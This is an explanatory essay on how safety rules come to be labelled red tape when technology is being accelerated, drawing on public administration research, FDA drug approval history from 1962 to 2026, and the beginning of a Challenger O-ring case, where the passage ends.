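# How safety rules come to be called red tape when technology is being sped up

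## What red tape is, and why useful rules get called by that name

Red tape is the everyday name for official rules and paperwork that use up people's time and achieve nothing. *A Classic Revisited* (Holzer, 2017) traces the phrase back about two centuries to the red ribbon around British government documents. The phrase has since become a term of abuse in many languages.

A safeguard, by contrast, is a rule, test, review or approval step meant to prevent harm, such as a clinical trial before a drug goes on sale or a second engineer's signature before a launch. Safeguards also take up people's time, so they can be mistaken for red tape. When a government or company organizes a push to develop or adopt a technology faster (an acceleration drive), the people running it look for whatever is slowing them down and find both useless and useful rules. They may then repeal a rule, reduce what it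 requires, or grant waivers, which let someone skip the requirement in one case while it remains in force. Sometimes the change is justified, but sometimes the reformers have only relabelled the rule, calling a safeguard red tape without showing that it had stopped serving its purpose. People have argued over which of these happened throughout the modern history of drug approval, spaceflight and aircraft, banking, software, British building safety and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

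### What counts as red tape

Most academic work on the subject starts from *Red Tape* (1977, reissued 2015), a short book by the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman. Kaufman conceded nearly every complaint about government procedures, including that they are messy, slow and often out of date, and that many times nobody can point to a good result. But government also uses them to keep tainted food and shoddy products away from the public, and to get help to the elderly, the disabled and the victims of floods, so what one person calls red tape can protect another.

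*Research synthesis on red tape* (Sa, 2017) traces Kaufman's reasoning through his book. Kaufman argued that people create procedures to meet someone's need, not to impose a burden, so a rule that looks senseless to one group may be another's "sacred protection". He added that the more a society cares about individual rights, the more procedure it will need. An agency that has to hold a hearing before it stops a pension is slower than one that can simply stop it, and the pensioner is better off for the delay.

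This explains where rules come from, but it is a poor guide to which ones to keep, because even rules that no longer do anything once had a sponsor. Barry Bozeman, the public management scholar whose work most later research builds on, counts a rule or procedure as red tape when it is still in force and still takes effort to follow, but does nothing for the legitimate purpose it was made for. *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (Pérez, 2022) summarizes the two ways he says a rule can end up like that. Some rules are "born bad", with no legitimate purpose from the start, while others are "good rules gone bad". People who want to modernize an industry usually allege, sometimes correctly, that a good rule has gone bad because it was made for older machines or a slower market.

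Taken literally, the definition excludes any rule that does even a little good, however many resources it takes to follow. At a 2010 workshop, many of the field's leading scholars agreed that rules with no benefit are hard to find, and Bozeman later proposed a looser version that compares what a rule contributes with the resources people spend on it. The strict version still has an advantage for safety rules, because it separates the claim that a rule does nothing from the claim that it does too little to justify the resources spent on it. A reformer can easily slide from one claim to the other, though they need different evidence. Some researchers call a rule that is burdensome to follow but does its job "necessary bureaucracy".

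Bozeman's definition requires someone to sort procedures into useful and useless, which is hard to do in a study. In 2000, Sanjay Pandey and Gordon Kingsley therefore defined red tape as "impressions on the part of managers" that burdensome rules and procedures are bad for the organization. This definition is better for some purposes, such as studying morale, because managers who believe that rules are harming the office will act on that belief whether or not they are right. But it also makes a safety review red tape once enough managers find it damaging, so calling the review red tape can no longer be a mistake. Of the two definitions, only Bozeman's can be used to judge whether a safety rule deserved its bad name.

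Researchers have confused the two definitions by citing Bozeman's and then measuring something closer to Pandey and Kingsley's. The standard method is to ask managers to rate their organization's red tape from 0 to 10. Steven Kelman of Harvard, one of the critics Sa reviews, objected that many studies then compare these self-reported scores with some other aspect of the organization's performance. If the same person supplies both scores, gloomy respondents will rate red tape high and performance low, so mood alone can produce a correlation.

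Leisha DeHart-Davis asked what makes a rule work, and she calls rules that do "green tape." *Green Tape and Public Employee Rule Abidance* (DeHart-Davis, 2009) lists five attributes of such rules: they are written down; following them brings about the intended result; officials apply them consistently; they control people neither too tightly nor too loosely; and the people they affect understand their purpose. She drew the theory from a study of city employees. Kaufmann, Borry and DeHart-Davis (2023), in *Can effective organizational rules keep employees from leaving?*, later found that staff in three local governments who saw these qualities in their rules were less inclined to quit. Their survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show that the rules were the reason.

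The valid link between rule and result is the reverse of Bozeman's condition, and it doesn't depend on whether people understand the rule's purpose. A rule can easily work without being understood. For example, a test may reliably catch a rare fault, but the engineers running it have never seen the fault, and the person who wrote the test retired years ago. That test works, but it is also the rule in the building most likely to be called red tape.

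### Who does the calling

Wesley Kaufmann (not Herbert Kaufman) and Mary Feeney suspected that complaints about red tape depend on more than the rules. For *Beyond the rules* (2014), they ran a survey experiment with 81 people, varying how burdensome a procedure was and whether it ended well for the person going through it. Both affected how much red tape people perceived, and by the same amount. People rated the same procedure as less red tape when they got what they wanted from it.

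That study had only 81 participants, but later research supports its result. Ingrams, Kaufmann and Jacobs (2021), in *Being Consistent Matters*, gave Americans a scenario about a jury duty summons. People perceived less red tape when officials applied the rules consistently and when the decision went in their favour, and consistency made more difference when the decision was favourable. Ahn and Campbell (2022), in *Red Tape, Rule Legitimacy, and Public Service Motivation*, had 558 South Koreans read about a small business applying to a COVID-19 relief fund, and those who read that it got the money saw less red tape in the application. In the largest test, *Not Just the Rules*, Hansen and Halling (2026) randomized both the demands of a procedure and its outcome among 1,624 Danes, and also analysed about 4,000 responses to a German survey on real dealings with public offices. They asked about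 burden without using the phrase red tape, and in both studies people felt less of it when the outcome was favourable.

People who complain about a rule after being refused may still be right, since a rule that turns away deserving applicants may well be a bad one. There can also be too few complaints. A pointless form attached to a benefit that everybody receives will draw few, so a government that looks for red tape by collecting complaints will miss some of it. The number of complaints about a rule is therefore a poor measure of whether the rule works.

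The amount of red tape people report also depends on how the question is worded. In 2012, Feeney compared the standard survey item, which defines red tape as burdensome rules that hurt the organization's effectiveness, with three other wordings. People reported the most red tape when the question gave no definition, so they seem to use the phrase more broadly than researchers do. According to Pérez, Feeney advised removing the term "red tape" from questionnaires because of its negative associations. Some governments do roughly the opposite by asking the public to send in examples of red tape.

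So far in experiments, explaining what a rule is for has done little to stop people seeing it as red tape. Kaufmann, Ingrams and Jacobs (2022), in *Rationale and process transparency do not reduce perceived red tape*, told Americans the reasons behind the steps for getting a driver's licence, and how officials had arrived at them, but their ratings of red tape did not change. Ahn and Campbell told some respondents that the rule served its goals, and others that stakeholders and experts had helped write it. Neither message had a consistent effect. Among people strongly committed to public service, hearing that the rule served its goals lowered perceived red tape, while hearing about the consultation raised it.

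That seems to conflict with green tape theory, which includes understanding a rule's purpose among its five attributes, and with *Green Tape in Organizations*, a guide that urges managers to give people a say in designing rules. The two may be compatible. A city employee who helped to draft a rule and has lived with it for years is in a different position from a stranger who reads one paragraph about it in an online survey. Still, a regulator who hopes to save a safeguard by publishing a good explanation has little evidence that this will work.

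The public does not reliably side with protection either, even when the trade-off is spelled out. In *Compliance burden versus program integrity protection*, Stenderup and Pedersen (2025) asked 2,004 Danish residents about reforms that would tighten or loosen documentation requirements in public services, which exist to protect programs from fraud and waste. People generally preferred to remove the requirements, whether the paperwork fell on citizens or on public employees, although preferences varied with political ideology, personal experience and policy area.

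How much red tape people report also depends on their position. Feeney and Bozeman (2009), in *Stakeholder Red Tape*, surveyed the managers of a government agency and the private consultants who worked for it under contract. They expected the consultants to see more red tape in the contracting process, but the managers saw more. Consultants' views varied with how appropriate they thought the agency's rules were and with how long their firm had worked there. The two groups dealt with much the same rules but reported different amounts of red tape, which suggests that these ratings don't simply describe the rules.

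These studies all concern benefits, licences, jury service and contracts. None involved engineers facing a safety review, so applying the findings to safeguards is an extrapolation. It seems a reasonable one, because safeguards often work by giving someone a bad outcome. They reject a design, delay a shipment or send a company back for more data, and the person affected knows exactly what they lost.

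### A check that costs $5m a year

The people a safeguard protects usually don't know they have benefited, because the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, and nobody can name the passengers or patients it would have hurt. This can badly distort decisions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a check costs a company $5m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1bn accident from 2% to 0.2%. The check saves an average of $18m a year in accident losses, but in most years there would have been no accident without it, so the company sees only the $5m cost.

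| | Check kept | Check dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check per year | $5m | $0 |
| Chance of the accident per year | 0.2% | 2% |
| Expected accident loss per year | $2m | $20m |
| Expected total per year | $7m | $20m |
| Chance of ten years with no accident | 98% | 82% |

The check costs $5m a year and saves an expected $18m a year, so the company should keep it. But only the $5m appears in the accounts each year, in a budget that some manager has to defend. If that manager drops the check and moves to another job four years later, there is a 92% chance that nothing will have gone wrong by then.

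Now suppose the company drops the check and ten years pass without an accident. This is very weak evidence that the check was unnecessary. If the check was needed, the plant has been running a 2% annual risk and had an 82% chance of getting through the decade without an accident. If the check was unnecessary, the annual risk was 0.2% and the chance was 98%. The quiet decade is only about 1.2 times as likely if the check was unnecessary, so someone who started at even odds should now think there is about a 55% chance that it was. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 this way would take about 165 quiet years, or seventeen similar plants with a quiet decade each. An accident in any one year is ten times as likely if the check was needed, so a single accident cancels the evidence of about 126 quiet years.

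A decade without an incident is even weaker evidence against a check that was running throughout. In that case the risk was 0.2% whether or not the check was keeping it that low, so nobody can tell from the record whether the check was needed. Yet it is natural for people who want to drop a rule to say, "We have had this rule for ten years and nothing has ever gone wrong."

This doesn't show that any particular check is worth its price. A check that removes nine tenths of the risk and costs $5m a year stops paying for itself once the underlying risk is below about 0.56% a year. Without the check, a plant with that risk has a 95% chance of going a decade without an accident, against 82% for the plant at 2%, so it is hard to tell the two apart from one decade of records. The case for dropping the check has to rest on other evidence, such as an engineering analysis, a count of near misses, or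 records pooled over many sites.

When people treat years without an accident as proof that a rule is unnecessary, each breach makes the next one easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalization of deviance in her work on the Challenger disaster. Politics also favors cutting rules, because regulators can publicize the cuts but can't show the public a failure that a rule prevented. In 2003, for example, American bank regulators posed with a chainsaw over a stack of rules.

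Rules can have invisible victims too. If a long review delays a good drug, the patients it would have saved are as hard to name as the passengers a safety rule saved from a plane crash. Real red tape also does damage. Pérez cites research comparing Britain and Italy that linked costly entry rules for new businesses to weaker competition and slower productivity growth among established firms. It would therefore also be a mistake to distrust people simply because they cut rules.

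### Telling reform from relabelling

Four questions help, and anyone can ask them on the day of the decision, before it is clear how things turned out.

Under Bozeman's definition, whether a rule is red tape depends on its purpose, so a reformer who cannot say what harm the rule was meant to prevent cannot say that it fails to prevent it. Pages of regulation, days of delay and hours of form-filling all measure burden, which useful rules also impose. A target to abolish a fixed number of rules by a fixed date is a warning sign, because the number is chosen before anyone has checked which rules are useless.

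Often the best reason to drop a rule is that something else now does the same job. If the company in the example installs a sensor that catches the same fault, the risk is 0.2% with or without the $5m check. Sometimes the hazard has gone because nobody uses the fuel or the material any more. But a replacement has to exist and work. If the check is dropped on a promise of future guidance, the risk is 2% until the guidance arrives and somebody follows it.

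When accidents are rare, the outcome can depend entirely on whether the burden of proof falls on the people who say the technology is safe or on those who say it is not. At a ratio of 1.2 per decade, neither side can prove much from the record, so the side that has to prove something will usually lose. Shifting the burden can also take away most of a safeguard's force without any change to its wording. For example, a review board that used to ask for evidence that a system was safe may now ask objectors for evidence that it is dangerous.

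A company that would bear the whole $1bn loss if the change is wrong has every reason to get the probabilities right. A company worth $100m cannot lose more than that, so the check is worth at most $1.8m a year to its owners, and dropping it looks like good management. The remaining $900m would fall on passengers, tenants or taxpayers, who probably had no say in the decision.

These four questions are about how people made a decision. A decision that does badly on all of them may turn out to be harmless because the reformers happened to target a useless rule, and a careful reform can still end in an accident. People who defend a rule should have to justify it too, because "safeguard" is also a label, and an official can attach it to a form that prevents nothing. Campbell, Pandey and Arnesen (2023), in *The ontology, origin, and impact of divisive public sector rules*, reviewed 164 sources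 on contested rules and describe a growing body of research that traces some of the burdens on citizens to partisan motives. Officials may well say that a form prevents fraud when its purpose is to keep eligible people from claiming a benefit.

### The cases that get written up

Most of the well-documented cases of relaxed rules ended badly, and that is why they are well documented. A crash or a fire leads to an inquiry with the power to demand memos and question witnesses, but nobody holds an inquiry when an agency quietly drops a rule with no ill effects.

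Suppose a hundred plants like the invented one drop the check and another hundred keep it. Over ten years, we would expect accidents at about 18 of the plants without the check and about 2 of the plants with it. Someone who read all twenty inquiry reports would find a dropped check in nine out of ten and could easily conclude that dropping a check nearly always leads to an accident, although only about 18% of the plants that dropped it had one. If the check had no effect, about two of the plants that dropped it would still have had accidents. Investigators would have found the missing check there too, and their reports might have read much the same.

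Histories of this kind are good evidence about how safeguards are lost, including who asked for the change, what they knew, who objected, and whether the objection reached anyone who could act on it. They cannot show how often relaxing a rule does harm, because that would require a count that included the relaxations nobody wrote about, and such counts are rare.

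## Faster drug approval, from 1962 to 2026

Until 1962 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it worked. Under a 1938 law the company had to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, and could start selling after 60 days if the agency had not objected.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, which many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. She thought the safety evidence was weak and kept telling Merrell that its application was incomplete, each time restarting the 60-day review period. Merrell complained to her superiors. Late in 1961, while the company was still pressing for approval, doctors in Germany and Australia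 linked the drug to severe malformations in newborn babies. It had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken tablets that Merrell had given doctors to try out on patients.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the FDA didn't object in time. They also had to supply "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that the drug did what the label claimed.

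The second requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted proof of effectiveness for years as part of a campaign against high drug prices, and the disaster brought him the votes. This mismatch, which critics of the law have emphasized, doesn't show that the rule was useless. When the FDA reviewed the drugs that companies had launched between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

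### The drug lag

In 1973 William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that had reached patients in Britain and the United States over the previous decade. He found that far more had come out only in Britain than only in the United States, and the gap became known as the "drug lag". Wardell later estimated that one heart drug, practolol, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year.

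The economist Sam Peltzman published a broader attack on the law, also in 1973. He used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that companies had launched fewer than half that number. He estimated that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines would have.

Peltzman's estimate has two weak points. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain before it had a comparable law, so the American rule can't explain the whole drop. He also judged how good drugs were largely by how well they sold once doctors had used them, which only works if doctors notice when a drug does nothing. The 1,050 ineffective products suggest that they often didn't. Wardell's example is flawed too, because practolol damaged some patients' eyes and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But other beta-blockers prevented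 deaths after heart attacks, and Americans got several of them years after the British did.

Before this work, it was easy to think of waiting for more evidence as the safe choice. Afterwards, the FDA had to answer for people who died while it waited. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s objected less to the drugs the agency rejected than to how long it took to approve others.

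People harmed by slow drug reviews usually go unnoticed, but people with AIDS were often young, knew which drugs were in trials, and could organize. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP brought about a thousand protesters to the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They argued that the acceptable risk of a drug depends on the alternative, and that someone with a year or two to live cannot wait for a trial that runs until enough participants have died. They wanted access to experimental drugs outside trials and wanted the agency to accept earlier signs that a drug was working.

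The FDA had already shown that it could move fast when the evidence was overwhelming. In 1986 monitors stopped the main trial of AZT, the first AIDS drug, because 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on the drug had. The agency approved AZT within four months of receiving the application. Not all the activists kept pushing for speed. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush approval of the new drug saquinavir without a large trial. Its members had by then seen several drugs reach the market without anyone learning how well they worked.

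### How the two fast routes work

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charges companies a fee when they submit a drug application. The FDA uses the fees to hire reviewers and works to a deadline for each application. At first it had 12 months from submission for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that offered a significant improvement over existing treatments. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) notes that Congress cut the standard period to 10 months in 1997. The FDA promises to decide nine in ten applications on time, whether it approves or refuses them. Since 2012, the review period for an entirely new drug has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so a standard review now takes about a year from submission.

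Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal. If the agency kept missing those goals, it would risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. Opponents said the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it judged. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

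The deadline does not change what a company must prove before it sells a drug, or require it to prove anything more afterwards. Congress at first kept the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, and began to loosen that restriction only in 2002. Until 2007, the agency could usually request further safety studies after approval but not require them.

Accelerated approval, which the FDA set out in a rule of December 1992, does move some of the proof to after the sale:

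1. The company has a drug for a serious disease that promises something existing treatments don't.
2. It shows that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or scan that stands in for what patients care about. A rise in immune cells can stand in for longer life with HIV, and a smaller tumor for longer life with cancer. The surrogate has to be "reasonably likely" to predict the real benefit.
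3. The FDA approves the drug and the company starts selling it.
4. The company runs a confirmatory trial to see whether patients do live longer or feel better.
5. If they do, the drug gets regular approval. If they don't, or if the company drags its feet, the FDA can withdraw it.

AZT showed how Step 2 can go wrong. A large British and French trial called Concorde gave the drug early to people with HIV who had no symptoms. Their immune cell counts went up, but after three years they were no more likely to be alive than people who had started later.

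Steps 4 and 5 are the safeguard that makes the bet reasonable, but almost everyone involved has a reason to neglect them. The company is already selling the drug, so it can lose a market by running a trial and has little to gain. Patients don't want to risk getting a placebo in a trial when their doctor can prescribe the drug. If the FDA withdraws the drug, it has to face people who believe the drug is keeping them alive.

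In September 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, 104 of which still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial was past its planned completion date. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale until 2023, four years after its confirmatory trial had failed. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 46 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 43% of these uses.

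### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published the best-known study of this question with the physician Jerry Avorn and a medical student, Evan Zucker. They examined the approval times of all the new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient is new to the market) that the FDA had reviewed from 1950 to 2004, and found that after 1992 approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. They then tracked the drugs once they were on sale. According to In Vivo Blog (2008), a drug industry news site, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the risk of withdrawal and 4.4 times the risk of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

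The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In July Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, and said that the FDA's records were missing "a whole bunch" of others. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received a black box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

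The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the deadline group and 11 in the other, so the finding depends on about two dozen drugs, and reclassifying four or five of them matters. The two sides also seem to have classified drugs differently, since 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority.

A 2012 study of 337 drugs by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and others further explained how deadlines might do harm. For priority drugs after 1992, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month of review as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992, approvals did not peak this way in the sixth month. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers run short of time at the end, when they should be settling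 the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and it may reduce the agency's next budget, whereas a poor approval may take years to come to light.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (an FDA economist) argued that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant.

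A third group, Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues, found something similar to Carpenter's result in a 2017 *JAMA* study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had safety events, such as boxed warnings and withdrawals, at about 1.9 times the rate of the others. But drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Reviewers probably clear the simple cases early and finish the hard ones near the deadline. If so, some of the extra risk comes from the drugs rather than the deadline, though a rushed last month would also do the most damage in hard cases. None of these studies can separate the two explanations, because nobody assigned deadlines at random.

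Even if Carpenter is right, the deadlines may have been worth it. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales and review and withdrawal times to estimate that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to companies and consumers combined, which they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they counted every drug that companies had submitted in the first two five-year rounds of the program and later withdrawn for safety. They blamed all of these withdrawals on faster review and assumed that no patient had benefited from the drugs, and estimated a loss of about 56,000 life-years.

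On those numbers, the benefit of faster approval was at least two and a half times the harm. A related summary by Philipson and Sun gives a narrower margin, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion against a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The life-years gained were converted from dollars, not counted in patients. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale. The fees came with deadlines but also paid for extra reviewers, so some of the gain would presumably have come from the added staff alone.

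### Vioxx, Aduhelm and Elevidys

Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck designed to be gentler on the stomach. The FDA approved it in May 1999, just inside its six-month deadline. The next year a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart. The FDA could not order a label change, and the two sides discussed the label for nearly two years before it described the finding. In September 2004 Merck withdrew the drug because a trial meant to show that it prevented growths in the colon had found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on a placebo.

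David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and told the Senate that 30% to 40% of those patients had probably died. If the lowest of these figures is right, about 26,000 people died, and a loss of little more than two years each would add up to the 56,000 life-years that Philipson and colleagues call an extreme upper bound. Graham's estimate is disputed too. Whatever the true toll, a longer review might not have helped much, because the risk became clear only after millions of people were taking the drug. The missing safeguard was a mandatory safety trial, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require one.

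Biogen stopped both main trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm early because they looked unlikely to succeed. A fuller analysis later suggested a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA told its outside advisers that it was not treating the drug's effect on amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, as a stand-in for benefit. None of the advisers voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval based on that same effect, and three advisers resigned. Around 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain.

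Biogen had until 2030 to deliver the confirmatory trial for Aduhelm, and at first charged $56,000 a year for the drug. It sold very little, and in 2024 Biogen abandoned it and ended the trial. The amyloid theory gained support from a similar drug, Leqembi, which won accelerated approval in January 2023 and by July had a positive confirmatory trial showing a modest slowing of decline. Its maker had that trial well under way before the FDA approved the drug. In December 2022 Congress had given the agency the power to require this, along with a quicker procedure for withdrawing approvals.

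Elevidys is a gene therapy from Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. In June 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five, because the treatment made their muscles produce a shortened version of the protein they lack. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics center, overruled staff who doubted that the protein predicted any benefit. Within months, the confirmatory trial missed its main goal, as treated boys did not move significantly better than boys on a placebo. In June 2024 Marks cited better results on secondary measures, overruled his reviewers again, and widened the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

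In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Sarepta's drug. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company first refused, then paused, and within days the agency let it resume shipments for patients who could still walk. In November the FDA added a boxed warning and removed patients who cannot walk from the label. The deaths were in the group for which there was the least evidence, but many families had fought for the drug and highly valued even a small chance of benefit.

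### Priority vouchers

The latest drive began in June 2025, when the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers. The FDA promised voucher holders a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. Makary, a cancer surgeon, wanted the FDA's specialists to discuss an application together, as hospital doctors discuss a patient's tumor, instead of passing it from office to office. BioSpace illustrated its article, *FDA Rolls Out Commissioner’s Priority Voucher Program to Speed Drug Reviews*, with a picture of people escaping a tangle of red tape. According to the FDA's web page *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the legal standard for approval stayed the same and the usual centers kept the final decision. Reviewers could also extend the time if they needed to.

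If an application spends months waiting between offices, removing that wait does not reduce safety. But nobody has published figures showing how much of a normal review is waiting, and the program also had other aims. A drug could qualify for a voucher by being affordable or made in America, neither of which affects how long it takes to check whether the drug is safe.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI 2026), a consumer group that wants the FDA to wind the program down, reviewed all 22 vouchers. Ten went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and CSPI could find no stated reason for 13. The FDA published its selection criteria in January 2026, after it had picked 18 of the 22 drugs. In April, President Trump ordered vouchers for psychedelic drugs, and the agency awarded three within six days. One group of reviewers reportedly had to drop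 its other work to handle a single voucher drug, and still asked for more time. Sanofi reportedly asked to take its diabetes drug out of the program because a political appointee had interfered in the review. Industry groups also asked for more openness, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

The first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher. That average does not measure how long the reviews took, because a company may get a voucher long before it files or when the review is nearly over. One drug was approved three days after its voucher.

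Makary's FDA offered other shortcuts. In November 2025 he and Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics center, described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a "plausible mechanism" pathway for diseases so rare that a normal trial is impossible. A company could win approval after success in a handful of patients, provided the treatment targets the known cause of the disease and the company keeps collecting evidence afterwards. Early in 2026 they wrote in the same journal that one main trial, not two, would be the default for new drugs. After Makary left in May 2026, Kyle Diamantas, another senior FDA official, backed away from policies Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

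The agency had meanwhile lost many of its people. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare drug reviewers. Marks was forced out that month. George Tidmarsh resigned as head of the drug center in November, and Richard Pazdur, the FDA's longtime cancer chief, took over and announced his retirement within weeks. Tracy Beth Høeg, a political appointee, then became acting head but had left that post by June 2026. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, in November. She had lost support in the Senate over her views on vaccines, the abortion pill and flavored vapes, according to Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*.

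By then the vouchers had stalled. Reuters reported on November 12 that the FDA had shelved the program, which the health department denies. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) gives both accounts and reports that the agency has approved 12 of the 22 drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, but has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left. Career scientists at the agency have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program.

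It is too early to say whether the vouchers made anyone less safe. The first voucher approval came in December 2025, and in the study by Downing and colleagues, about a third of new drugs eventually had a safety event, with a median of 4.2 years before the first one. Some of the 12 are new doses or uses of drugs that patients have taken for years, such as Wegovy and the antibiotic Augmentin, so a lack of safety problems with them would be little evidence that the rest are safe. CSPI cites a study in the *BMJ* that found 38% more safety changes to the labels of drugs that went through the FDA's earlier fast routes, though a label change can be a sign that the follow-up is working.

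### Putting the case to the four questions

The 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and to wait while the government checked the proof. Reformers in 1992 could say exactly what the proof was for, and their user fees paid for more reviewers without changing the standard. To the extent that applications had been waiting for a reviewer, the delay really was red tape. The voucher program kept the same standard on paper, but its promoters never showed which of the months it cut from review had been idle. The best argument against them is that the reviewers, who knew how the time was used, asked for more of it.

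Accelerated approval removed a safeguard, the trial showing a drug's real benefit before it goes on sale, and required that trial after approval instead. The later trial was often delayed or never done, and until 2022 the FDA had no clear authority to insist that it be under way when the drug was approved.

Approval shifts the burden of proof in practice, whatever the rule is. Before approval, a company with a failed trial has to explain why the drug should go on sale. With Makena and Elevidys, the trial failed when the drug was already on the market, so the FDA had to make the case for withdrawing it.

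It is harder to say who bears the loss here than in most industries, because patients are harmed by both slow approvals and bad drugs, and those who asked for speed were often the ones a bad drug would hurt. Companies pay for some mistakes. Merck agreed in 2007 to settle Vioxx claims for $4.85 billion. But a company that sells a drug under accelerated approval earns money for every year that its confirmatory trial is late. In 2022 Medicare changed that for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm by refusing to pay for it outside clinical trials. Medicare covers most Americans old enough to have Alzheimer's, so Biogen had almost no one left to sell the drug to.

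## Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX: how safety margins shrink without a decision to shrink them

Congress and the FDA pushed for faster drug approval in public, through laws and published deadlines, so critics knew what to object to. Spacecraft and aircraft have lost safety margins more quietly, through small decisions by people who mostly believed they were following the rules. The best-studied example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

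Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift the Shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings. On the morning of Challenger's launch the rings were cold and stiff, and hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, but it had been burning them since the Shuttle's second flight.

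### Four years of burned seals

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident went through the records flight by flight to see what engineers had found and how managers had responded at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster program.

| When | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
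| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal if the first one failed | Listed the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Burned rings on both boosters | Calculated that a burn could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory, and kept flying |
| January 1985 | Soot had blown past the first ring in several joints after a launch at 53°F, the coldest so far | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
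| June 1985 | A ring had burned 0.171 inches deep and never sealed, and its backup had burned too | Imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying, and waived it for each of the next six flights |

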